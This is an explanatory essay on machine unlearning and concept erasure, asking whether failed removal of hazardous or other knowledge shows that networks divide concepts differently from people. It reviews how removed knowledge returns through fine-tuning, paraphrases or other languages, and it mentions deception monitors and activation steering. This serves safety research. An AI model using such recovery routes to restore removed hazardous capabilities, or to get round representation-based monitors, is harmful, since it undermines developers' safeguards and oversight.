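# Unlearning and concept erasure as evidence about whether learned knowledge follows human concept boundaries

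## Unlearning, concept erasure and the question they bear on

Machine unlearning means changing a trained neural network so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen material. In the related technique of concept erasure, researchers edit the vectors that a network computes internally so that nobody can read a chosen attribute, such as gender, from them. Both start from a category that people have defined. For instance, a developer might want a language model to know nothing about hazardous virology but still know the rest of biology.

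After such removals, knowledge that seemed to be gone often comes back, or useful knowledge disappears along with the target. These failures are a practical problem for anyone who relies on the removal, but they may also be evidence about whether networks divide up what they learn along the same lines as people do.

### Parameters, representations and fine-tuning

A neural network consists of simple processing units, or neurons, in successive layers. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight, and the weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the model processes an enormous number of examples during training, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. No programmer enters the fact that Paris is the capital of France. If a model can supply that fact, it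 is somewhere in the combined values of the weights, and nothing in ordinary training reserves a particular group of weights for it.

The parameters stay fixed while people use the model, but the representation varies with the input. The representation is the vector of activations (a long list of numbers) that the model computes for that input. In an image model, the early layers typically respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into more complex patterns such as faces. Training produces these features without anyone specifying them in advance, so if a network has something like a category of faces, the boundary of that category may differ from the one a person would draw.

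Developers first pre-train a language model on a large and varied body of text, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images, and adjusts the weights that already encode this knowledge. Most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning, and someone else can also use fine-tuning to restore the removed knowledge with little compute.

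### From deleting data to deleting knowledge

*Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces the early work on unlearning to the "right to be forgotten" in Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy regulation, which lets people ask a company to delete their data. A search engine can comply by removing links from its index, but a neural network has no such entry to remove, because training on the data has already changed its weights.

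Formally, unlearning starts with a model trained on data $D$. The forget set $F$ is the part of $D$ whose influence must be removed, and the retain set $R$ is the rest. Training a new model on $R$ alone is sure to remove that influence, and methods that need less computation are usually judged against this retrained model. Because training involves chance, the comparison is between distributions of models rather than two single models. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) adopts a definition under which unlearning is exact if the procedure yields the same distribution over parameters as training on $R$ would, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below some tolerance $\tau$.

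Under this standard, the model need not fail every question about the forgotten material, because a model that never saw $F$ may still give partly correct answers by learning or inferring some of it from $R$. A model that refuses all such questions can therefore seem to have forgotten more than the retrained model while resembling it less.

Exact unlearning is practical for some systems. In a scheme called SISA, developers split the training data into $N$ separate portions, train one model on each, and combine the models' outputs. To delete data, they retrain only the model whose portion contained it, which takes roughly $1/N$ of the computation needed to retrain everything. This works because the developers set the boundaries between portions before training. A large language model is normally trained on all its data in a single run, and Liu points out that both retraining it and finding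 the data to leave out are expensive. To remove Harry Potter, for example, someone would have to find every reference to it in a trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads).

Researchers therefore start from the finished model and adjust it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the general form of most such methods, which look for parameters $\theta$ that make a weighted sum small:

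$$\lambda_f L_f(\theta) + \lambda_r L_r(\theta)$$

$L_f$ is low when the model has lost the target, $L_r$ is low when it still does well on the retained data, and the weights $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_r$ set the balance between them. Many methods add a penalty for moving far from the original parameters. The simplest choice for $L_f$ is the ordinary training error on the forget set with its sign reversed, which trains the model to predict those examples badly. Researchers call this gradient ascent.

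Meanwhile, according to Liu, unlearning expanded from private records towards copyrighted books, stale facts and dangerous capabilities. By 2024 researchers had the WMDP benchmark (a standard set of exam questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity) and an algorithm named RMU for making a model fail those questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes, in its research programme for models that anyone can download and modify, tamper-resistant unlearning, which withstands attempts to teach the knowledge again.

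Someone making a privacy request can supply the data to be deleted, such as a photograph, but for this wider kind of request, nobody can supply all the text from which a model learned a subject like virology. Xu and colleagues note that a fact or capability may derive from records that no one can identify. Liu gives the example of the association between Joe Biden and the US presidency, which appears in news articles, books and casual messages. The scope of the request is also unclear, since forgetting Biden might or might not include forgetting the colour of his cat. Yoon and colleagues raise the same question about a request to forget Stephen King, which might mean his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the films.

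In these cases the forget set is only a sample of a category, and the retain set has to show where the category stops. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) go further in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, claiming that the retain set defines what a method in effect forgets. The retrained model also becomes hypothetical. To find out how it would behave, someone would have to decide which documents belong to virology and pay for the training run, and usually nobody does either. Yoon and colleagues conclude that such projects should not be called unlearning, and would keep the word for the deletion of a precisely listed dataset. They have a point about guarantees, but the looser usage is common, and requests to remove a category are the ones that bear on concepts, since deleting a list of photographs tells us little about whether a network has a category of virology.

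### Erasing a concept from vectors

Concept erasure developed separately, from work on fairness. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied word embeddings, which assign each word a vector so that words with similar meanings lie close together. Its main example had 300 dimensions and was trained on Google News articles. Differences between such vectors often capture relations between words: subtracting "woman" from "man" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". Unfortunately, it also gives nearly the same result as subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

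Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a single direction in the space captured much of this gender association. They removed the component along that direction from words that are neutral by definition, such as "nurse", but kept it in words such as "queen". So from the outset the task involved a distinction that people had drawn, in this case between stereotype and definition. The embedding already reflected that distinction to some extent, since a linear classifier could separate the gender-neutral words from the words that are gendered by definition.

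Later researchers extended the task from stereotypes to any attribute, and from word embeddings to the internal representations of language models. One method, INLP, trains a classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors and uses the classifier's weights to find the part of the space to delete. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) recast the problem as a game between an eraser and a linear predictor that tries to recover the concept. LEACE (2023) provably prevents every linear classifier from recovering the concept while changing the vectors as little as possible. That guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In the experiments of *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), a nonlinear classifier could still identify gender with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure.

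*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) later combined the two lines of research. Its method targets a whole concept, as concept erasure does, but changes the model's parameters, as unlearning does. It uses the language model itself to classify whether text contains the unwanted concept, then lowers the probability that the model generates such text.

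### Two ways that removal fails

Unlearned knowledge often returns. Yoon and colleagues cite several studies in which a paraphrase, a question in another language or a small amount of fine-tuning brought back content that a model had supposedly forgotten. Unlearning also often removes neighbouring knowledge. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) removed biology from small language models, which damaged the models' knowledge of adjacent subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, more than their knowledge of remote ones.

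Suppose a developer wants to remove knowledge of baking from a model. After unlearning, the model fails every question about bread and cake. Then someone fine-tunes it on a dozen cake recipes, and it can again describe how to make bread, although none of the recipes mentioned bread. The developer repeats the unlearning more aggressively. This time fine-tuning doesn't restore the knowledge of bread, but the model can no longer explain how yeast ferments beer.

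Bread came back with cake, which might mean that the model had represented them together all along and the first attempt had only suppressed them. Beer was lost along with bread, which might mean that the model grouped those two by their use of yeast and never had a category for "baking".

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

That reading touches on a much broader claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes that the physical world can be described by short summaries that keep nearly everything that matters at a distance, and that these summaries are the high-level concepts people ordinarily use. A wide variety of learners, including artificial ones, should therefore arrive at roughly the same concepts. If that is right, a capable network trained on the same world should also have concepts such as "tree" and "car".

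*Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review of Wentworth's work, illustrates the reasoning behind this idea with a mouse fleeing from a cat. The movements of the cat's individual hairs make no difference that the mouse could predict, but the cat's position and direction do, and they would also matter for many purposes besides escape. Learners with quite different goals therefore have reason to track the same few things.

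The evidence for convergence is mixed so far. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) see ample evidence for it. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already had the concept, and engineers have had success grafting together parts of separately trained networks. But *Natural Abstractions* cites experiments in which networks with the same architecture, given the same data in the same order, still learned different representations. Those experiments used small mathematical tasks, so it is hard to know how far the result applies to concepts like "tree" or "virology".

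Wentworth insisted that the hypothesis needs empirical testing, and said in 2021 that the tools for it did not yet exist. Erasure looks like one such tool because it intervenes on a network. Most other evidence comes from observation, and an observer looking for human concepts may find them because those are the ones they know how to recognise. Wybitul and colleagues similarly argue that research into the internal workings of networks is useful to the extent that it predicts what happens when someone intervenes, and that unlearning is a natural test case. The hypothesis and erasure also both seem to concern whether a category that people can name is a unit in the model. If it is, one would expect to be able to remove all of it without damaging related categories.

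### The question and two answers to it

So when an attempt to remove a human category fails, does the failure show that the network divides its knowledge differently from people?

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal essay by a member of a team that tested how well unlearning withstands retraining, argues that networks learn whatever weights are useful for prediction and do not organise themselves by capability. The same weights end up supporting many behaviours. What looks to people like one coherent skill is a by-product of that structure and has no module of its own, so an unlearning method has nothing separate to remove. On this view, the difficulty does not come from failing to find the right algorithm, and its author suspects that the goal of robust removal with little compute may be incoherent.

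The other answer is that removal fails because the methods are weak or the target was poorly specified. Removal can fall short even when no concept is at stake. In a 2023 competition that Liu describes, entrants received a small image network and an exact list of the faces it had to forget. On the organisers' measure, retrained models scored about 0.19, the winning entry about 0.12 and plain gradient ascent about 0.06. This gap is no reason to think that the network represented faces in an unusual way. Peleg and colleagues found that existing methods improved substantially when given training data that more carefully separated what to forget from what to keep. This suggests that some of the apparent mismatch came from how the target was specified.

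## What it means for knowledge to follow a human concept boundary

Someone who says that a network has a concept of baking, or lacks one, could mean several things, and removing knowledge from the network tests only some of them. At least four claims are worth keeping apart:

1. Sorting: the model divides cases into members and non-members of the category as people do.
2. Representation: the category has its own direction or region among the model's representations.
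3. Storage: the category has its own parameters, so that someone could cut it out and leave the rest of the model intact.
4. Independence: nobody, the model included, could infer what lies inside the category from what lies outside it.

Each can hold without the next. Take a model that has learned which mushrooms are poisonous. It might get every species right and yet represent mushrooms purely by botanical family, so that the death cap lies next to its edible relative, Caesar's mushroom, and the label "poisonous" attaches to species one at a time. The model sorts as people do, but it has no region for poisonous mushrooms. (Something has to separate the two groups by the last layer, where the model produces its answer. The representation claim is more informative about earlier layers, whose vectors the model also uses for other purposes.)

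Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations $a$ and $b$. The sum $a+b$ is large for texts about cooking, and the difference $a-b$ is large for texts about chemistry. The two subjects have separate directions, at right angles to each other, but the weights that feed either neuron help to compute both signals. Deleting the first neuron turns the sum into $b$ and the difference into $-b$, which spoils both signals. Concept-erasure methods instead subtract the component along the cooking direction, which would preserve the chemistry signal. But the weights that computed the cooking signal would remain. The edit might not affect the model's knowledge of cooking either, because detecting that a text is about cooking is different from knowing how long to boil an egg.

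Whether a piece of knowledge is independent of the rest depends on how facts in the world are related and how well the model reasons, as well as on how the model is organised. If a model stored the seven times table in its own module, someone could delete that module cleanly, but a model that could still add would work out 7 × 8 by adding eight sevens. Knowledge can also be independent without being stored separately. Nobody can infer a telephone number from general knowledge, but the weights that encode it may also encode many other things.

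The storage claim is the least likely of the four to hold by default, because ordinary training sets no weights aside for a category. In a chapter of *The Conceptual Mind*, Bradford Mahon proposes that human concepts consist of the connectivity between brain regions rather than sitting in specific regions. If he is right, the storage claim may be false of two people who agree perfectly about what a horse is, so it would be odd to make it a condition for sharing a concept.

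### Natural latents and translation between agents

The most precise version of the natural abstraction hypothesis concerns only sorting and representation. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two well-separated chunks of gas in a container. Each agent explains the relation between the parts with a latent variable, such as temperature, which it includes in its model but does not observe directly. Alice and Bob may use quite different latents even though their predictions match.

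A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it satisfies two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that once we know $\Lambda$, learning one part gives us no further information about the other.

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The second is redundancy: either part is enough, by itself, to fix $\Lambda$. In other words, there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that

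$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

Temperature comes close to satisfying both. We can estimate it from any one chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk doesn't help us predict the motion in another.

Suppose someone flips a coin, writes the result on two slips of paper, then rolls a die for each slip and adds that number. One slip might read "heads, 4" and the other "heads, 1". The coin result is an exact natural latent because either slip reveals it and the slips are otherwise independent. The full contents of the first slip also satisfy mediation, but they fail redundancy because the second slip does not reveal the first slip's number.

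Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives a condition for translating between two agents' latents. If both latents satisfy mediation, Alice can guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Redundancy is sufficient because everything the two parts have in common must pass through Bob's latent, or the parts would not be independent given it. Each part reveals Alice's latent, so the parts have it in common, and Bob's latent must contain it. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, as each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's latent to be a function of each, either part alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition. When both agents' latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

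In the slips example, Bob might use the first slip's full contents as his latent, and Alice could recover the coin result by ignoring the number.

The guarantee also tolerates error. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Alice's latent after seeing one part, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the information the parts still share once we know Bob's latent. Then someone who knows Bob's latent has at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a complete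 toss-up. Someone who knows the coin's exact bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result.

The majority result is not a natural latent, because two batches with a majority of heads still share information about the coin's exact bias. But translation in this direction requires only that Alice's latent be redundant, which helps because many human categories are coarse in the same way. Suppose a person calls a coin "heads-heavy" when heads wins the first batch, and a model tracks the exact bias. The person's category could be recovered almost perfectly from the model's number, but so could a category for coins that gave over 60% heads, about as well. The theorem ensures that the information needed to draw the person's boundary is available, but the bias doesn't make that boundary the only reasonable one.

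This supports a weak form of the sorting claim. If a human category satisfies redundancy, and a network's internal variables fully account for how the relevant parts of the world are related, then the network has the information needed to sort as people do. It supports the representation claim even less. In the slips example, Bob could encode the first slip as a single number from 1 to 12, using odd numbers for heads and even numbers for tails. His number determines the coin result exactly, as the theorem requires. But a linear predictor, which applies a single cut-off to that number, would be right at most 7 times in 12, barely better than chance. Heads has no direction of its own in Bob's encoding, and its "region" consists of six scattered points.

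The theorem concerns random variables, not the parameters that compute them, so it does not address storage. It would apply equally to two networks that compute identical latents, even if one used separate weights for each latent and the other shared every weight among them.

### Objections to the hypothesis

The first complaint in the 2023 critical review of Wentworth's work was that the theory doesn't address how information is encoded. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The output of such a function may contain all the information in the input, but nobody can recover it in practice. If a network encoded "tree" this way, the concept could meet every condition stated in terms of information and still be useless to an observer. Wentworth agreed that the results up to that point did not deal with this. In practice, a network is unlikely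 to scramble a variable so thoroughly, because its later layers have to use it with fairly simple operations, but the theorem doesn't imply this.

The reviewers also objected that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into parts. In their example, two particles are always on the same side of some point, so their positions share information that a latent could capture. But a physicist could equally well describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and then the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replied that physical locality strongly favours some divisions over others. The reviewers were unpersuaded, because centre-of-mass descriptions are ordinary physics. The 2025 theorem doesn't settle the dispute, since it assumes that Alice and Bob can agree on a division. The choice is especially unclear for a language model, where the parts could be sentences,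 documents, or the events that the documents describe.

The review's third complaint was that the theorems applied only in infinite limits. For example, the rotation speed of a gear in a machine matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theory of what remains relevant at infinite distance would miss it. This complaint is weaker now because Wentworth and Lorell's later result applies to finite systems and includes error bounds.

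However, it requires the two agents to agree exactly in their predictions about the chosen parts, which people and language models never quite do. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) addresses a similar difficulty. It treats a network's internal model of the world as a transducer, a device that turns one sequence into another. Because real networks train on slightly different data, it looks for convergence that holds even when the transducers behave slightly differently. The paper also gives reasons to expect more convergence as models improve, because training seems to favour simple structures and fewer representations work for many tasks than for one.

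Learners might also converge because they are alike, rather than because of the structure of the world. If one of two otherwise identical systems has a black-and-white camera, it will not form the concept "blue". A defender of the hypothesis can fairly reply that it concerns what systems with suitable senses can learn, but each such qualification makes the hypothesis harder to refute. The problem is acute for language models trained on human writing, because they could pick up human categories from the text whether or not those categories reflect the structure of the world.

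Finally, human concept boundaries change. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that groups of people on different continents arrive at similar concepts without coordination, but rejects the idea that concepts exist ready-made with fixed boundaries. People split, merge and rename them as their explanations improve, as they did when they stopped classifying whales as fish. The paper's criterion for a natural division is that the parts of a description should neither duplicate one another nor add anything spurious. A learner that avoided duplication would store what horses and donkeys have in common only once, so removing "horse" would either damage "donkey" or leave most of the knowledge about horses in place. Concepts that meet this criterion may therefore be hard to remove separately.

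### Why a natural concept might come back

Redundancy could also reverse the usual interpretation of failed unlearning. Suppose a natural latent links $X_1$ and $X_2$, and someone erases everything a model learned from $X_1$. The latent is still a function of $X_2$. If Carol lost all record of her first 1,000 flips, she could still say with near certainty which side had won, but she could not recover the order of those flips.

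By the same reasoning, a model that had lost its knowledge of baking but still knew some chemistry might work out the general principles of baking again after seeing a few cake recipes. The 2023 review compares this to a person who first sees snow late in life and learns the concept from very few examples. If natural concepts are the ones that many different observations reveal, it should be hard to stop a capable learner from acquiring them, and their return after unlearning would support the hypothesis.

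However, redundancy guarantees only that a function from $X_2$ to the latent exists. It doesn't determine how much data or computation a learner needs to find it. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems that must cope with losing individual inputs to keep track of redundant variables, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem. The argument also depends on the forget set leaving out some of the data that reveals the latent, since otherwise no second copy remains to learn from.

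Knowledge may also return because it never left the weights, which is a simpler explanation than inference. To separate the two explanations, researchers can give the same recipes to a control model that never saw the category in training. If the control learns about baking as quickly as the unlearned model, inference is enough to explain the recovery. If the unlearned model learns much faster, unlearning probably only suppressed the knowledge. The kind of knowledge that returns also helps separate them, because a model might infer the role of yeast from other things it knows, but not the exact wording of a deleted recipe.

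Even a recovery that passes the control is only modest support for shared concepts. In the coin example, a learner could also recover "over 60% heads" from the second batch, and few people would call that a natural concept. If the hypothesis is true, we would expect recovery by inference, so it shouldn't count against shared concepts. But it does little to show that the recovered category has the boundary people gave it.

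### Five categories

Spanish seems easy to sort, because a few words are usually enough to identify it, except in mixed speech or when the alternative is a closely related language such as Galician. Either half of a page reveals the language, which satisfies redundancy, but the two halves also share a topic, so language alone fails mediation. A capable model should therefore have the information, and very probably a direction for it. That doesn't settle how the model stores its knowledge of Spanish. Much of what it can say in Spanish, such as the capital of France, is not knowledge of Spanish and should survive the removal. Independence holds for only some of the vocabulary. Anyone who knows the Portuguese *noite* and the Italian *notte* can guess what *noche* means, but knowing those languages doesn't help with guessing that *perro* means "dog".

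The definition of a natural latent helps to separate two variables that "horse" can refer to. One is whether a given animal is a horse, which we can read from its silhouette or from the DNA in almost any of its cells. The other is what horses are like in general, which we estimate from many animals, much as we estimate the bias of a coin from many flips. Unlearning aims to remove the second kind of knowledge, but much of it also follows from facts about donkeys, zebras and mammals. A model that forgot every sentence about horses could presumably still work out that they have four legs, give milk and would do badly on a diet of fish. So although "horse" is about as good a candidate for a shared concept as one could find, there is little reason to expect it to satisfy the storage or independence claim.

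"Gender" can refer to a person's sex, a social identity or a class of nouns, and a word's association with gender can come from its definition or from a stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction in the embeddings they studied, which suggests that something like the representation claim holds there. But a biography can reveal a person's gender through the first name, the pronouns or the sports the person played at school. This redundancy makes gender easy for a model to learn, but it also means that an erasure method has many traces to remove. If some survive, we have to ask which meaning of gender the method was meant to remove.

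One person's birth year is hardly a category, and the natural abstraction hypothesis gives no reason to expect a unit for it. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) describe a similar target in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, a philosophical paper on what unlearning ought to achieve. In their example, a man called Dorian wants a model to forget a false allegation of fraud, which it learned from a few forum posts, while still describing him as an entrepreneur and a skilled gardener. Failure to unlearn such a fact separately would show only that individual facts share parameters. These facts are useful because we can often rule out that the model inferred them. Someone who learns that Dorian left school in 2001 can guess his birth year roughly, but if a model recovers the exact year after retraining on the birth years of strangers, it must have retained the information.

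"Hazardous virology" differs from the others because people draw its boundary by what somebody might do with the knowledge, not just by what a virus is made of and how it reproduces. What somebody might do depends on their equipment, which vaccines exist, and what is already public. The same method for growing a virus may be useful to both a vaccine manufacturer and a terrorist, so two nearly identical passages can fall on opposite sides of the boundary, and the boundary can move without any change in biology.

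Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, says in a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that he expects an AI's concepts to match human ones fairly well where they serve pure prediction. He would not be surprised, for example, to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less of a match for concepts that concern possible actions, and "hazardous" is one of these. A model that cannot lose hazardous virology without losing some ordinary virology may therefore have exactly the same concept of a virus as a virologist, who couldn't forget one without the other either.

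However, Yudkowsky's distinction may matter less for how a model classifies text than for how it stores knowledge. People write a great deal about which pathogens are dangerous, and learning where they draw the line helps a language model predict this writing. The model might classify passages as hazardous quite reliably, and even have a direction in its activation space for doing so, but still store the hazardous facts in parameters it also uses for other knowledge.

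### What different safety plans require

Whether a failed removal is worrying depends on how someone wants to use the concept. A filter that blocks dangerous requests needs only the sorting claim to be true, and the sorting can happen outside the model. Aslam and colleagues give the example of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that sometimes reproduced public code almost exactly. Its owners left the underlying patterns in the model and added a filter that blocks exact matches.

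Plans to read or steer a model depend on the representation claim. A monitor might watch for a direction that indicates deception, and an engineer might shift the activations along a direction for honesty. The 2023 review considers a more ambitious possibility, that advanced systems will represent human values in some simple way, so that aligning them would largely mean pointing them at that representation. All of these plans require the representation to keep its meaning in unfamiliar situations, but its weights can also serve other purposes. Researchers who failed to remove "deception" from a model would therefore learn very little about whether they could detect it.

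Cutting knowledge out of a finished model does need the storage claim, or at least some way of separating the relevant parameters first. A person who objects to a model containing the information at all also needs it cut out. Aslam and colleagues compare such a person to a citizen whose government has recorded their movements and promises never to use the records. The promise doesn't address the citizen's complaint, which is that the government has the records.

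If the removal is meant to keep a capability from users who can supply related facts, the independence claim must also hold. Training a new model without the unwanted material avoids the storage problem but still depends on that claim. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, did this for version 2.0 by filtering explicit images out of the training data. According to Aslam and colleagues, the new version was less able to produce such images, so the remaining data evidently did not make up for everything the company had removed.

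## The argument from failed erasure to mismatched concepts

People who treat a failed erasure as evidence of mismatched concepts seldom write out the whole argument. For a category C, it might go like this:

1. Researchers aimed a removal method at C.
2. If the model had held C as a unit, the method would have removed C and only C.
3. The method did not do that. Some of C came back, or something outside C disappeared.
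4. So the model does not hold C as a unit.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its three premises, and most experiments leave room to reject any of them. Even if the conclusion is true, it doesn't show that the model's concepts differ from human ones, since a model could draw the same boundary around C as people do without storing C separately.

### What the method aims at

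A removal method works from a set of examples, and the same examples can fit many categories. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that are both called unlearning. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples, as a privacy request requires. Unlearning, in the paper's narrower sense, removes the whole category the examples represent, so the resulting model should resemble one that never saw any member of that category.

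These goals can require very different changes. Suppose a model learned from 10,000 cake recipes and the forget set contains 50 of them. A model trained on the other 9,950 would know just as much about cake, so perfect untraining would leave the original model almost unchanged. Someone who hoped to remove the model's knowledge of baking would count this as a complete failure, but that failure would not be evidence about the model's concepts.

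Triantafillou and colleagues find signs of this confusion in published results. Methods built for untraining did very badly at removing the effects of corrupted data when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples. Gradient ascent on a particular answer can shift probability to its paraphrases. This is a failure only if the aim was to remove the idea as well as the wording. An ability such as detecting edges in images may come from so many kinds of example that no natural forget set exists.

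Developers can improve a target by trial and error. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) compares this to designing rewards for reinforcement learning, where engineers revise the goal each time the system finds an unintended way to satisfy it. This approach seems sensible, but premise 1 may be false of the early attempts, in which case their failures should be treated as very weak evidence.

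### Whether a unit would come out cleanly

Premise 2 assumes that the method works. If gradient ascent fails to remove a memorised telephone number, nobody concludes that the model had an unusual concept of the number. According to Barez and colleagues, fine-tuning methods typically mask a capability and leave the patterns that produce it largely intact. If so, premise 2 is false for most methods in use, whatever the model's concepts are like.

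It also assumes that nothing outside C depends on C. Yoon and colleagues require an unlearned model to match one retrained without the forget set. They conclude that if the forget set contributed to some other capability, a correctly unlearned model must lose that capability too, to the extent that the retrained model lacks it. So if a model learned about fermentation partly from bread recipes, correctly unlearning bread would also remove some of its knowledge of beer. A method that preserved the knowledge of beer might be very useful, but it would not meet their definition of unlearning.

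Finally, it assumes that nothing outside C implies anything in C. Suppose a model knows two facts, A and B, that together imply a third fact in C. If someone deletes the third fact, the model can work it out again from A and B, even if that fact was stored separately, as with the seven times table. To prevent this, they could remove A or B, which goes beyond the target, or disable the model's ability to draw inferences, which would ruin the model. They could also try to teach the model to draw every inference except this one. But networks tend to learn simple functions, and an exception for one pair of facts is not simple, so a little fine-tuning would probably reverse it, or else it would damage the model's reasoning more widely.

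Such problems lead some researchers to doubt that anyone can separate hazardous capabilities from benign ones. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and that removing all of it would be far too broad. They accept that some items, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, could be removed from the training data, but they advise policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge, which is often fairly localised, from capabilities, which can emerge from combinations of individually harmless pieces of knowledge. Removal can also backfire, since a model that knows nothing about security flaws may be worse at avoiding them.

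Others are more hopeful. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) includes unlearning among the ways to remove capabilities that would help someone make explosives or bioweapons, while acknowledging that it often isn't robust and may have side effects. One reader replied in the comments on scasper's *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023) that developers need to remove only small parts of biotechnology, which may be self-contained enough to take out without much harm to the rest. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) partly supports both sides, describing standard methods as effective on isolated targets, such as the biographies of fictitious authors, but damaging to neighbouring skills when the target is dual-use.

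The hopeful reply succeeds to the extent that dangerous knowledge consists of details that are hard to infer. The chemistry example may overstate the problem, because a particular model might be unable to derive a formula that is derivable in principle, and knowing a formula is not the same as knowing how to make the chemical. But how much can be inferred is mostly a question about chemistry and biology, so dual-use subjects are a poor place to look for mismatched concepts.

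### Whether the removal really failed

Premise 3 depends on how the effects of unlearning are measured. Bogen and colleagues note that a user can put the missing information into the prompt, and the model can then reason with it as if it had never been removed. In that case a correct answer doesn't show that the knowledge was still in the weights. Nor does a correct answer after extensive fine-tuning, since enough material will teach any capable model the subject from scratch. Apparent damage to neighbouring knowledge can also mislead, because it may be unclear which side of the boundary a test question belongs on. For example, a test on brewing might ask what yeast does to sugar, which a baker would also know.

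Unlearning tests can also miss failures. Privacy researchers often check whether an attacker can tell that particular examples were in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that a model could pass this check for every example in the forget set and still retain its knowledge of the category.

### Five explanations and what they predict

A failed removal therefore has at least five possible explanations. The method may be too weak, or the examples may specify the wrong target. Facts inside the category may depend on facts outside it, or the reverse. The model may share the human category but scatter its knowledge of it across weights that also do other work. Or the model may really draw its boundaries elsewhere. These explanations lead us to expect different things from further experiments:

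| Explanation | Retraining on part of C | Rewording the questions | A better method | A better forget set | A model trained without the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak method | The rest of C returns quickly | Recovers answers | Fixes the failure | Helps little | Lacks C and keeps its neighbours |
| Badly specified target | Adds little, because the parts of C that the examples missed never left | Recovers answers if the examples were all in one style | Removes the wrong thing more thoroughly | Fixes the failure | Lacks C only if the filter used a better definition |
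| Real dependence | C returns no faster than in a model that never saw it | Helps if the prompt supplies related facts or encourages reasoning | Does not help | Removes more of C only at its neighbours' expense | Works out part of C, or lacks some neighbours too |
| Shared concept, scattered storage | The rest of C returns quickly, and little else does | Recovers some answers | Helps if it can adjust many shared weights precisely | Helps little | Lacks C and keeps its neighbours |
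| True mismatch | Some of C stays lost, while lost knowledge outside C returns | Recovers answers that the model groups with something else | Makes a cleaner cut in the wrong place | Helps only by listing C piece by piece | Lacks C and keeps its neighbours |

These are rough expectations, and several explanations may apply to the same failure. Still, the last column helps detect real dependence. When developers leave the data out from the start, nothing has to be removed from the weights, so scattered storage and mismatched boundaries shouldn't matter much. If a model trained this way still has some knowledge of C, that knowledge must have come from the remaining data.

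Better methods should eventually let researchers tell whether erasure fails because the methods are weak or because learned knowledge doesn't follow human concept boundaries, but only slowly. Someone who blames the methods can always say that they aren't good enough yet. A series of increasingly powerful methods that all failed in the same places would count against that explanation.

### How much a recovery should change our minds

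The return of knowledge after retraining is the most common kind of failure, and also one of the least informative. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose we are considering only two explanations, mismatch and a weak method, and think them equally likely, so that the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that knowledge would return with probability 0.95 if the concepts were mismatched and 0.90 if the method was weak. When we observe a recovery, we should multiply the odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

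$$\frac{0.95}{0.90} \approx 1.06$$

One recovery raises the probability of mismatch from 50% to about 51%. Ten independent recoveries would raise it to only about 63%, and ten experiments with similar methods are far from independent.

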